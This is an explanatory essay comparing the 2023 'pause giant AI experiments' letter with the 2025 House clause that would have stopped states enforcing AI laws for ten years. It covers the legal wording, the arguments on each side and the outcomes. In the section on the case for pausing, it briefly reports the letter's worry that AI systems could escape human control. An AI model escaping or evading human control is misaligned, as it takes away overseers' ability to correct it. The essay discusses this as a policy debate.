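# The 2023 AI Pause Letter and the 2025 Proposed Ban on State AI Laws: Two Moratoria Compared

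## What each proposal would have stopped

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the "pause letter"), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asked artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. The second proposal (the "state-law moratorium") was a clause in a budget bill that the US House of Representatives passed on 22 May 2025. It would have kept the states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The pause letter would have left governments free to regulate AI while training stopped, whereas the state-law moratorium would have let AI development continue while state rules went unenforced.

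Supporters of both moratoria presented them, at least in part, as ways to preserve the status quo, but whether a proposal does that depends on the baseline, meaning the version of the status quo it is compared with. In March 2023, the status quo could have meant the AI systems that then existed or the pace at which laboratories were replacing them. A six-month pause would have preserved the systems but interrupted the pace.

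### The pause letter

Staff at the institute wrote the letter after consulting AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. It had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023.

The signatories asked "all AI labs" to immediately stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4", the language model OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. They gave no date by which training could resume. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors", so that no laboratory could gain by continuing while its rivals stopped. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium", though the signatories did not say which governments, under what law, or with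 what penalties.

The signatories asked for a halt to only the largest new training runs. A training run is a long computation over a large body of data that produces an AI model, which a laboratory can then offer to the public for months or years. They wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and they wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that the pause would not ban all AI research or withdraw products already on the market, and would affect only "a very small pool of actors".

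The letter does not say how to measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4". In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute suggested the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy, so that a pause could cover every run above some threshold, but it named no threshold. It also described the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". Neither size nor computation is an exact measure of ability, since better methods can give a laboratory a more capable system from the same amount of computation. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size and training computation secret, so outsiders could not have known exactly which systems the pause covered. The institute warned that signatories might not share its interpretations.

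Meanwhile people were supposed to build the missing rules, and the letter has two lists of them. The laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". AI developers were also to work with policymakers on a longer programme:

- regulators dedicated to AI, with the ability to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
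- ways of marking AI-generated material and tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification, and legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that the signatories expected, especially to democracy

Most of this is law or needs law to work. The pause was meant to stop the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 while legislators and regulators worked faster than before.

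### The state-law moratorium

The 2025 proposal was subsection (c) of section 43201 of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. The rest of the section gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI.

Two versions of the House wording are in circulation, and people often confuse them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's draft, released on 11 May 2025, barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI. House leaders rewrote the clause before the floor vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comparative Print*, a computer-generated document that marks changes between drafts, shows that they widened "regulating" to "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating", confined the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce", and added an exception for laws that carry criminal penalties.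 *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, an article from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, quotes a committee spokesperson who said the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026), a law journal article written after the episode was over, still quotes the committee draft.

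The text that the House passed appears in full in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), a page by an advocacy group that opposed the measure. For ten years from the day the bill became law, no state, city or county could have enforced any law of its own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" three kinds of technology:

- An *artificial intelligence model* is a software component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs.
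- An *artificial intelligence system* is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI.
- An *automated decision system* is any computational process that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, to replace a human decision or materially influence it. The process may derive from machine learning or AI, but also from statistical modelling or data analytics.

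The definition of an automated decision system is the broadest, because it does not require any AI. It would seem to cover a credit score from an ordinary statistical model of the kind lenders used decades before GPT-4. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a set of answers for the free-market R Street Institute, supporters Frazier and Thierer (2025) called the definitions broad and said they appeared designed to cover future technologies as well as current ones.

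The 2025 proposal would have barred states from enforcing AI laws, though press accounts sometimes described it as a ban on enacting them. Legislatures could have gone on passing such laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made this point in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) and added that states were unlikely to bother with laws they could not enforce.

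### What the exceptions would have saved

The official summary of the U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) lists four kinds of state law that would have stayed enforceable:

1. laws whose primary purpose and effect is to clear legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as permits and procurement so that people can adopt it more easily
2. laws that put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, civil liability, tax and so on) unless federal law imposes the same requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it equally on other technology that does a comparable job
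3. laws whose only fees and bonds are reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable technology without AI
4. provisions that carry a criminal penalty

Generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud or discrimination, apply whether or not AI is involved. Most of the dispute over the moratorium's reach was about these laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who backed the moratorium, told a House hearing that states could still use consumer protection laws that do not target AI, according to the IAPP.

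The bill's grammar makes that less certain than Obernolte suggested. In the House-passed text, "and" joins the conditions on a law's purpose, requirements and fees, and "or" sets apart only the criminal exception. Read literally, the text required a law without criminal penalties to meet all three conditions to be exempt. A state law against deceptive selling treats AI like everything else, but its primary purpose is not to help AI spread, so it would have survived a literal reading only if a court decided that it did not "regulate" AI. The official summary treats the conditions as alternatives. Frazier and Thierer do too, and they expected courts to read an ambiguous text narrowly, because American judges often presume that Congress does not mean to override the states' traditional powers unless it says so clearly. Courts probably would have done so, but the protection for ordinary state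 law would still have depended on how judges interpreted the clause.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act is an example of a law the 2025 moratorium would have blocked. In force since May 2024, it requires certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, and it creates civil liability for consumer protection violations that involve AI. Cantwell listed it among the laws that states could no longer enforce. Iskandar Haykel's *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reviews state laws individually and rates this one "likely" to be preempted, because both the disclosure duty and the liability single out AI.

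The California Consumer Privacy Act would mostly have survived the proposed 2025 ban. It gives people rights over their personal data and applies to companies based on their revenue or how much data they handle, whatever technology they use. Frazier and Thierer cited it as an example of a law that would generally stay enforceable. Cantwell agreed that the ban would not block state privacy laws entirely, but expected it to block the parts that deal with automated decisions, such as a consumer's right to opt out of profiling.

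Even critics of the measure had considerable doubt about how it would apply to laws between these cases. New Hampshire restricts its own state agencies' use of AI. Cantwell expected the moratorium to apply to such laws where agencies buy commercial AI products. Haykel thought New Hampshire's law would probably stand, since it did not appear to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. The outcome might have depended on the four words that House leaders added before the vote.

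### Preemption

The House tried to preempt state AI laws. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes valid federal law prevail over state law. Courts often set aside a state law only when it conflicts with federal law, but Congress can also say outright that states may not enforce laws on some subject. Lawyers call this express preemption, and Frazier and Thierer classify the moratorium that way.

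The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, distinguished preemption from a moratorium in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). Preemption replaces state laws with a federal statute, it argued, while a moratorium suspends state power for a time and need not put anything in its place. Frazier and Thierer have the stronger case on the legal terminology, since Congress has preempted state law before without writing a substitute. They cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access and set up no federal tax instead. But the think tank's distinction fits the 2025 text, which did not require Congress to write any new AI law. Existing federal law would have continued to apply to AI, and Congress could have added to it at any time in the ten years.

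### The two side by side

The proposals differed most in how binding they were. The pause letter was voluntary, so a laboratory that ignored it risked only some embarrassment. Under the proposed ban, a company facing enforcement of a blocked state law could have cited the federal statute as a defence in court, and the state would have lost.

No leading laboratory stopped training in response to the letter, and no government ordered one to. The House passed the larger bill containing the state-law moratorium by 215 votes to 214. After several attempts to soften the moratorium, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

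| | Pause letter (March 2023) | State-law moratorium (House-passed text, May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Enforcement of state and local laws that regulate AI or automated decisions |
| **Addressee** | All AI laboratories; governments as a fallback | States, cities and counties |
| **Duration** | At least six months, with no end date | Ten years from enactment |
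| **Compulsion** | None, unless governments stepped in | Binding federal law |
| **What may continue** | Other AI research, use of existing systems, all rule-making | All AI development, federal law, and state laws within the exceptions |
| **Outcome** | No leading laboratory paused | Passed the House; removed in the Senate |

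## The case for pausing large training runs

The Future of Life Institute's argument in the pause letter runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems are becoming competitive with people at general tasks. They could spread propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs and eventually escape human control.
2. Nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" these systems, including the people who build them.
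3. A change that large calls for careful planning, and the planning is not happening, because the laboratories are racing each other.
4. Developers should therefore build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. The larger the possible effects, the better justified that confidence must be.
5. Nobody has such confidence about systems beyond GPT-4, so laboratories should stop training them while people write the rules and tests that could supply it.

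The case for a pause depends mostly on the institute's demand for confidence in advance, which put the burden of proof on developers. Without that demand, someone could accept that GPT-4 was capable, that nobody fully understood it and that planning was poor, and still think that the best way to learn more was to build the next model. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, made the burden explicit seven months later in *AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023), a written statement for a US Senate forum, where he argued that if a developer cannot prove a system suitable for release, nobody should release it.

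A month earlier, OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computation. The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now." On paper, the two disagreed about when to slow down. The institute also cited the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines whose drafting it had coordinated in 2017, in support of a duty to plan.

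### The race as the departure

The Future of Life Institute's wording makes the race look like a departure from normal life and the pause like a return to it. The institute dated the "out-of-control race" to "recent months", suggesting that the laboratories had previously been on a calmer course. It also promised an "AI summer", in which people would enjoy the systems they already have and society would get a chance to adapt. The alternative was to "rush unprepared into a fall". An AI summer would normally mean a boom, because researchers call a period of failed promises and scarce funding an AI winter.

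The line about "unelected tech leaders" fits this picture less well. The institute wrote that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated" to them. In March 2023 the companies already had the power to make those decisions, although "delegated" suggests that the public held it and was about to hand it over. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief from that April, points out that the United States had only a voluntary framework for AI risk, and that a company could follow it and still accept the risks it created for everyone else. The institute was asking to change the existing state of affairs.

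Much of the rest of the letter is an explicit request for change. "Stepping back" from the race means reversing direction. Refocusing research on safety and reliability would have moved staff and money away from the work the laboratories had chosen. The regulators, audits and liability rules listed in the letter would have given the United States institutions it did not have.

The Future of Life Institute wanted to keep the ability of the most advanced AI systems at its existing level so that governments could catch up. A pause, the institute wrote in its policy brief, "would hold the moving target still". This was a narrow aim with a practical reason, because people had some experience of GPT-4 and none of its successors. It was also the closest the institute came to claiming to defend the status quo. The letter does not contain that phrase or any argument that existing arrangements deserve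 to continue because they exist.

### The pause as the drastic step

In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* (2023), Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued against a pause. He described trial and error as "the usual human path" to new technology and argued that OpenAI was already following it by releasing weaker systems first and learning from what went wrong. A government moratorium, he argued, would interrupt that process. He thought the institute was demanding "nearly perfect foresight", which people have never had, and cited the failed forecasts of mass famines in the 1970s and of moon colonies.

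Those failed forecasts count against both sides, since "the next model will be safe" is also a forecast. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQs that it might be wrong about where AI was heading, but argued that the implications would be profound if it was right. Tegmark's Senate statement answers Bailey more directly. Tegmark wrote that the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A serious enough accident can stop an industry from continuing to learn by trial and error.

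A pause would also have allowed time for trial and error with the systems already in use. Peter Stone, a University of Texas computer scientist quoted in the institute's brief, wanted "a little bit of experience" with how people use and misuse them before anyone raced to build the next. However, Bailey's charge is fair when applied to the standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute cited as a precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but the standard in those principles is only that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk", which is much weaker.

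Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to any slowing of research. VentureBeat reported that, in an online discussion with the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who also opposed the pause, he called the idea "a new wave of obscurantism", or deliberate withholding of knowledge. He was "all for regulating products" that reach the public, but saw no point in regulating research and development, which produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. He also expected future systems to have a different design from GPT-4 and to be much easier to control. LeCun has not softened his position since, and in TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he compares a US block on foreigners' use of two Anthropic models to a ban on the printing press.

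A model can reach the public without ever becoming a product, which is a problem for LeCun's otherwise attractive line between research and products. His own employer, Meta, had given only restricted access to its language model LLaMA, but someone leaked it in early March 2023, and after that anyone could copy it. The Future of Life Institute used the case in its brief to argue for protections against leaks. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark compared AI with research on dangerous viruses, which governments regulate inside the laboratory because waiting for a finished product would be too late. How good that comparison is depends on how dangerous an unreleased model can be, which LeCun and Tegmark disagreed about.

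### Enforcement and rivals

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he saw no way to pause effectively "without getting governments involved". When asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he asked what that would mean if others did not stop (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Cory Booker said "There will be no pause" because no body existed to enforce one, according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*.

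The Future of Life Institute asked for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would verify it, a gap that Kahn (2023) noted on the first day in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The institute's FAQs do not address enforcement directly. Instead, the institute said there that the laboratories might like to pause but feel pressure to keep up with each other, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve this pressure. Pichai's answer suggests that the institute was right about the pressure, but it does not explain who would get the companies to commit.

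The fuller reply came in the policy brief. Training a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and only a few companies supply them, so governments can monitor computing power more easily than data, talent or algorithms. The Future of Life Institute proposed three controls:

- governments would require a risk assessment before anyone got access to large amounts of specialised computing power
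- chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to check who their customers were
- software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs

This design is plausible, but most of it did not exist in 2023. It needed new laws and modified hardware, which governments and chipmakers would have struggled to produce within six months. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, more or less conceded this when the six months were up. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) quotes him as saying that the steering wheel and brakes "don't even exist right now".

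Critics also asked what China would do. The technology investor Daniel Petre saw "no way" that the Chinese or the Russians would stop (Meyer, 2023, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*). Bailey added that powerful AI was more likely to be safe if Americans or Europeans built it than if laboratories under authoritarian governments did.

In its FAQs the Future of Life Institute replied that nobody "wins" by building a system they cannot control, and that six months was too short for others to catch up. The second argument works only for a short pause. The letter asked for *at least* six months, and by September Tegmark wanted anything more powerful than existing models put on hold until it met agreed safety standards (The Decoder, 2023), which might take years. A pause that long would have needed China's participation. Tegmark thought China could be persuaded, telling Albergotti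 that Beijing had cracked down harder on its technology companies than Washington had, and that the Communist Party was terrified of a Chinese company building a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and overthrowing it. That may be a fair reading of the party's interests, but it was a guess about how a government would behave, and no agreement backed it up.

### Benefits, thresholds and hype

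According to VentureBeat, LeCun argued that a pause would itself do harm, because a system better than GPT-4 would help a great many people, for instance in education and health care. Tegmark gave his fullest answer in his Senate statement, where he wrote that with refinement and imaginative use, the AI systems of 2023 could deliver nearly all the benefits that people had "thus far conceived". That leaves out any benefits nobody had thought of yet. A six-month pause would have meant a modest delay, but under an open-ended one, the people LeCun had in mind might have waited a very long time.

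OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the institute had missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). But the institute's suggestion to set the limit by training computation had some merit at the time. Its policy brief reproduces an outside estimate that GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation to train as the next largest model, Google's Minerva. If that was right, governments could have set a limit at GPT-4's level that would not have covered any existing rival.

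Altman soon faced the same difficulty. In May he asked senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems, and Senator Jon Ossoff asked him to define them. According to the official record of the U.S. Senate hearing, Altman answered that computation was the easiest measure, but that he would prefer to define the systems by what they could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. The institute's threshold was vague, which was a real fault in a request for immediate action. But any rule for the most powerful systems needs a threshold, whether it pauses their training or requires licences for them.

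Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accused the institute of "unhinged AI hype" that helped companies sell their products, as Meyer reported. The institute had cited her 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, as evidence of the risks. She replied, in comments quoted by Kahn, that those risks were about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the environment and to public information, and had never been about "too powerful A.I." The letter's footnotes partly support her charge of hype. For the claim that AI was becoming human-competitive, the institute cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a study by researchers at Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

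The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that the Future of Life Institute was worrying about speculative dangers while proposing nothing against the harms of existing systems, such as misinformation spread through carelessness, leaked personal data and the unpaid use of artists' work. The institute answered that it cared about present harms too, had supported other measures against them, and saw no need to choose between the two. It told people who thought talk of human-level AI was hype that the systems were growing more powerful and that nobody knew their upper limit.

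Kapoor and Narayanan were right about the pause itself. It would have left every existing system in use, so it could not have reduced the harm those systems were doing. The institute's proposals for liability, audits and labels on AI-generated material might have reduced it, and governments could have adopted all of them without a pause.

### What the laboratories did

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, responded to the letter only by saying that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. Google kept developing models, releasing the language model PaLM 2 on 10 May and announcing that a next-generation model, Gemini, was "still in training" (Google, 2023). It had just merged its two main AI research teams into Google DeepMind to build "more capable systems, safely and responsibly".

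OpenAI, whose GPT-4 set the letter's limit, was unusual because it rejected the letter but may have come close to observing the pause. In April, Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that in May he told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start within six months. Altman did not present this as a concession. He said that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the Future of Life Institute had left out, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. One example is the plug-in that OpenAI released in late March to let GPT-4 browse the internet, which the pause would have allowed.

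Journalists who checked in the autumn found no pause. Hurst (2023), in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, pointed to two new models, Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) described the supposed pause as "more like a firing gun". They were right about the speed of the industry, but Llama 2 and Claude 2 are weak evidence of defiance, since neither was clearly more powerful than GPT-4. Gemini is a better example, although in May 2023 nobody outside Google could have known whether it would surpass GPT-4.

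The heads of the companies acknowledged the danger. In May, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a short statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Future of Life Institute (2023) responded on 30 May that there had still been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

Some of the people behind the letter had never expected a pause. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk said in June he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record. Tegmark told Albergotti much the same in September, saying that his main goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, and that he was overwhelmed by how well that had worked. By then, Congress had held hearings and European legislators had strengthened their draft AI law. But in a statement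 the Future of Life Institute published that month, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained of "lots of photo opportunities" and pointed out that no new laws had passed.

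## The case for halting state AI laws

In May 2024, while Congress was still debating what to do about AI, Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on it. Later that month, the R Street Institute published an essay by Adam Thierer, a senior fellow, who wrote that some critics wanted to stop AI development, but "the pause most needed today is on overzealous regulatory proposals". The proposed moratorium on state laws began partly as a response to people who, like the signatories of the pause letter, wanted to halt the technology.

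Thierer called his idea a "learning period moratorium". For a limited time, Congress would block new AI regulators, new licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, along with state and local rules that got in the way of a national market. This would give small firms room to experiment and policymakers time to find out which problems needed new rules. He was as worried about Washington as about the states, and complained about the Biden administration's long executive order on AI. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would stay in force. States would keep some of their traditional fields, including education, insurance and law enforcement. Federal departments would spend the time reviewing how their existing rules applied to AI.

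### From an essay to a budget bill

Thierer (2024) presented the idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee that June. The following spring, a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked for advice on state AI laws, and Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, ranked the options. He preferred that Congress preempt state barriers comprehensively, but he doubted that it could agree on a federal framework. His second choice was a moratorium, which he said offered "a way out of this predicament". Opponents later attacked the moratorium because it did not ask Congress to settle on any rules.

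On 9 May 2025, Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, again urged Congress to choose either preemption or a moratorium. The committee released its draft two days later. *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (The Markup, 2025) reported that the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, said the measure was necessary to resolve a patchwork of state regulation, and that the committee approved the budget bill on 14 May by 30 votes to 24, along party lines. Thierer endorsed the measure a week later in his *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*.

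Representative Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in the House, later called it "a messaging amendment" that its backers never expected to get out of committee (Route Fifty, *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says*, 2026). Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the clause, and said she would have voted no if she had known (StateScoop, *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*). The House vote is therefore poor evidence that a majority had thought about halting state AI laws and wanted to.

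### The internet as the model

Supporters began with the history of the internet. Thierer told the House that Congress and the Clinton administration had allowed it to be "born free" in the 1990s. There was no federal internet bureau, and entrepreneurs did not need approval from "50 different state Computer Control Commissions". American firms went on to lead most of the world's digital markets, and by 2022 the digital economy made up about 10 per cent of US output. Thierer argued that AI deserved the same start and that existing law could deal with most of its harms. He saw no reason to "abandon our winning formula" for Europe's approach, which he said the states were importing. More than 1,000 AI bills had been introduced across the country in under five months.

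On this view, the state bills depart from America's usual approach, which the moratorium would preserve. Thierer and Frazier objected most to two kinds of bill. The first kind regulates the largest AI models directly, as California's SB 1047 would have done if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. They argued that because many leading laboratories are in California, the state would in effect have written rules for the whole country. The second kind, which includes Colorado's law, tries to prevent discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions about such things as jobs, housing and health care. They thought these bills treated new products as guilty until proven innocent.

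Thierer's history is broadly right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. Congress chose to regulate the internet lightly and wrote parts of that choice into law, including a provision that barred states from keeping companies out of telecommunications. It had made no such choice about AI. States also regulated the internet. California passed its consumer privacy law in 2018, four years before the 2022 output that Thierer cited, and other states followed.

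Supporters treat those privacy laws as a warning. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, counts 19 of them in AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025). He recalls an executive at a large technology company telling him that the company could be legally defensible but perhaps never "technically compliant". In IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*, Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, describes the differing state privacy laws as "not ideal" but "manageable", because they have come to share concepts. But he expects less agreement on AI, and thinks that differing state rules for the most advanced models would be "really damaging". The privacy laws seem to have cost companies money and caused them trouble without stopping the industry from growing.

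### The patchwork

Supporters called AI laws that differ from state to state a "patchwork". They said the same system could be "high-risk" in one state and ordinary software in another, that states divided responsibility differently between the company that builds a system and the company that uses it, and that many bills defined AI differently. A large company can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a start-up may decide not to launch in some states, or at all. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025 that 50 sets of rules would be "quite bad" and would slow OpenAI down, but supporters mostly spoke for smaller firms, which they called "Little Tech".

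There was little evidence of what those firms would pay. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimate by Rinehart that a California law on automated decisions would cost each company about $20,000 in the first year. The foundation asks readers to imagine adding more states. But the California law was aimed at larger businesses, so the estimate is of little use for predicting a start-up's costs, and the cost of a second state's law depends on how much it repeats the first. States can also exempt small firms. Colorado's legislators considered exempting businesses with under $10 million in investment and $5 million in revenue, but shelved the bill in May 2025.

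Kak and Myers-West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, replied that the complaint about a patchwork was "not grounded in fact". They pointed out that two-thirds of states had laws against AI-generated fake pornography, half had laws against deceptive AI-generated election material, and legislators in at least eleven had proposed limits on health insurers' use of AI to deny claims. These narrow measures against obvious abuses are fair examples of what states had mostly been doing, and an honest company would have had little trouble complying with the first two. But they don't address the worry about SB 1047 or Colorado's law.

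Frazier and Thierer also mention that lawmakers from more than 45 states had formed a working group to write a uniform law on AI discrimination, and that the group had coordinated the leading bills, including Colorado's. This weakens their case, because legislators who are trying to agree on a common text are working against a patchwork. Thierer could still object that the bills defined their terms inconsistently, but in his 2024 essay he had suggested agreements between states as a fallback if a national framework proved impossible.

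In September, after the Senate had removed the moratorium, the foreign policy think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that no single state was about to set national AI policy. Colorado had passed a sweeping law that placed extensive duties on developers, but other states had so far declined to follow, and Colorado's own leaders were thinking of revising it. Carnegie judged a general ban on state AI laws "likely unnecessary for now" and thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of AI models. This fits with Thierer's advice to the House committee, a month before it released its draft, that a moratorium should "at a minimum" stop states from regulating the most powerful systems. Tech Policy Press' *Why both sides are right and wrong about a moratorium* likewise argues for a much narrower measure than the House's.

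In May 2025, the patchwork of state AI laws was mostly a forecast. Obernolte had said as much in March, when he warned that Congress had limited time to act "before the states get too far ahead". The moratorium was meant to address what might happen next, so it is hard to describe it as keeping things as they were. A forecast can still be a good reason to act early, and the Future of Life Institute had relied on one too.

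### How the bill differed from Thierer's proposal

| | Thierer's proposal (2024–25) | House-passed text (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **New federal AI rules** | Restricted | Allowed |
| **New state AI laws** | Restricted | States could pass them but not enforce them |
| **State AI laws already in force** | Left alone | Unenforceable unless exempt |
| **Colorado's law, passed but not yet in force** | Counted as new, so restricted | Unenforceable |
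| **Fields left to the states** | Some, including education, insurance and law enforcement | None by name |
| **Work to do in the meantime** | Federal departments review their existing rules | None required |

Thierer's version can fairly be described as preserving the status quo, since governments would have kept their existing rules and added few new ones. Even his treatment of Colorado's law is defensible. The law was not due to take effect until 2026, so halting it would not have removed any protection already in force.

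The House text went further because it would have stopped states from enforcing existing laws, such as Utah's disclosure law, which had been in force for a year. The House also dropped the federal half of Thierer's plan, so the moratorium would have shifted authority from the states to the federal government, whatever its effect on innovation. The House probably dropped that half because control of Washington had changed. President Trump had started to undo Biden's AI policy in January 2025, which Thierer welcomed as a "course-correction", and supporters of the moratorium now had much less to fear from federal agencies. They also wanted Congress to write a national law, so it made sense to leave Congress free to do it.

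Some supporters described the measure as if it still matched Thierer's proposal. Rinehart wrote that it "simply stops states from creating new, AI-only regulations for a while". American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, a fact sheet from a start-up lobby, said the pause applied only to laws that were "not yet implemented" and that controlled how companies design and train AI models. The House text contained neither limit. It covered "any law or regulation" outside its exceptions, and applied to automated decision systems as well as models.

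Other supporters openly acknowledged the change. When the Senate took up its version, the National Retail Federation backed a halt to enforcing "both future and existing" state laws, in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. In a set of answers for R Street, Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that the House measure would "halt or reverse" many state efforts and shift authority to the federal level. Rinehart, despite his description of the text, wrote that the moratorium "flips this equation" by taking options from legislators to give companies certainty. He thought this was the strongest argument against the moratorium, and would have been content with one half as long. All three defended the change on its merits, which is a better argument than calling it a pause.

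### Governor Polis

The moratorium's most persuasive supporter was Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's AI law. His office told the Reason Foundation that he favoured preempting state law "for several years to give Congress time to figure this out". It added that a patchwork of state laws would leave both consumers and companies worse off.

When Polis signed his state's law in 2024, he wrote a letter warning that state-by-state regulation could deter competition and asking Congress for "a needed cohesive federal approach". Rinehart found it "remarkable" that the same official should pass a law and then ask to have it paused, but the request was consistent with that letter. Polis wanted national consumer protection to replace his own state's law, and saw a halt as a way to get there. His support is a stronger argument for the idea of a halt than for the House text,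 which offered a longer halt than he had asked for and did not promise a national law.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had joined Polis in calling for a special session to repair the state's law. Like Polis, he wanted Congress to write a federal framework, but in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* he urged it to reject a "blanket and broad moratorium". He recalled that in 2019 he had called a comprehensive federal privacy law the best solution, provided that it let state attorneys general protect consumers. He and Polis disagreed about whether Congress should block state AI laws before it had written a federal framework.

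Thierer also cited Newsom's veto and a remark by Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, about a "patchwork quilt of regulations". These show that some Democrats shared the worry, but a veto is also evidence that states can correct themselves. Colorado's legislators later voted to delay their law, but that autumn Thierer said in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that it was still due to take effect the next year and would cause the problems Polis had predicted.

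### States as the usual lawmakers

Opponents saw the moratorium itself as the break with normal practice. Forty state attorneys general called it "irresponsible" and asked Congress to drop it. On 3 June more than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states and both parties, objected that it would "halt a broad array of laws elected officials have already passed". Their letter, quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), lists laws that protected patients, made AI use more transparent to consumers, and defended artists.

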